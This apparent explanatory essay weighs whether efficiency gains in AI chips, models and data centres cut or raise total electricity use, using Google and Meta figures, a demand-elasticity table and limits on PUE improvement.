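Google presents efficiency as a way to "decouple AI's growth from its associated environmental impact". On this view, demand for AI would have grown anyway, and efficient chips, models and data centres keep its energy use far below what it would otherwise be. The record of the 2010s supports this view, because computing grew severalfold while energy use barely changed.

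S&P Global reports that Google's operational emissions fell 2% in 2025, while its data centres used 38% more electricity. The fall in emissions does not show that Google's electricity use has stopped growing with AI. The 2% figure uses the market-based method, under which Alphabet's emissions from purchased energy were 2.8 million tonnes of CO2e, compared with 15.1 million under the location-based method.

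The opposing view is that efficiency gains create more demand. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, cites a finding by Meta that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains led to new uses of AI. Meta has direct knowledge of its own systems, but the finding includes no comparison with how much electricity it would have used without the gains.

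That missing comparison is what divides the two sides, and the answer depends on the elasticity of demand. Take the middle of the range for 2022, 290 TWh. Energy per unit of work had fallen by about two-thirds since 2015. If the price of computing fell in step, and everything else that drives demand would have been the same, the constant-elasticity formula gives the energy use of a world without the efficiency gains:

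| Elasticity of demand | Energy use in 2022 without the gains | Effect of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 TWh | Saved 590 TWh |
| 0.5 | 505 TWh | Saved 215 TWh |
| 1 | 290 TWh | None |
| 1.2 | 232 TWh | Added 58 TWh |

Some people estimate the energy saved by multiplying today's workload by the old energy per operation and subtracting actual energy use. This method corresponds to the first row, which assumes that customers would have bought just as much computing at three times the price. The last row is the Jevons paradox. All four rows fit the same historical record, so we can't tell from that record whether efficiency caused a rise in total energy use or prevented a larger one.

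The evidence suggests that total energy use falls when efficiency gains save only electricity. Better cooling barely changes the price of a token, so almost all of the saving remains unless the site is short of power. Short-run estimates suggest that gains that save chip time also reduce total energy use, but by less than the gain itself. In the long run, the price elasticity of demand could well be above 1, since cheap tokens have made agents affordable, but nobody has measured it.

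A rebound in energy use requires both an efficiency gain and elastic demand. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for computing is elastic. It also predicts that the efficiency of chips and data centres will approach physical limits, after which energy use would grow in proportion to demand.

The argument about limits is strongest for buildings. A data centre that lowers its PUE from the industry average of 1.56 to Google's 1.09 saves 30% of its energy, but reaching a perfect 1.0 would save only another 8%. Machine utilisation has a ceiling too, so Google can't repeat its 1.4-fold gain many times. The argument is weaker for models, where improvements accounted for a factor of 23 in Google's 33-fold fall. Some of that came from one-time changes, such as adopting a mixture-of-experts design, but nobody knows how much less computing a model of a given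 ability could need.
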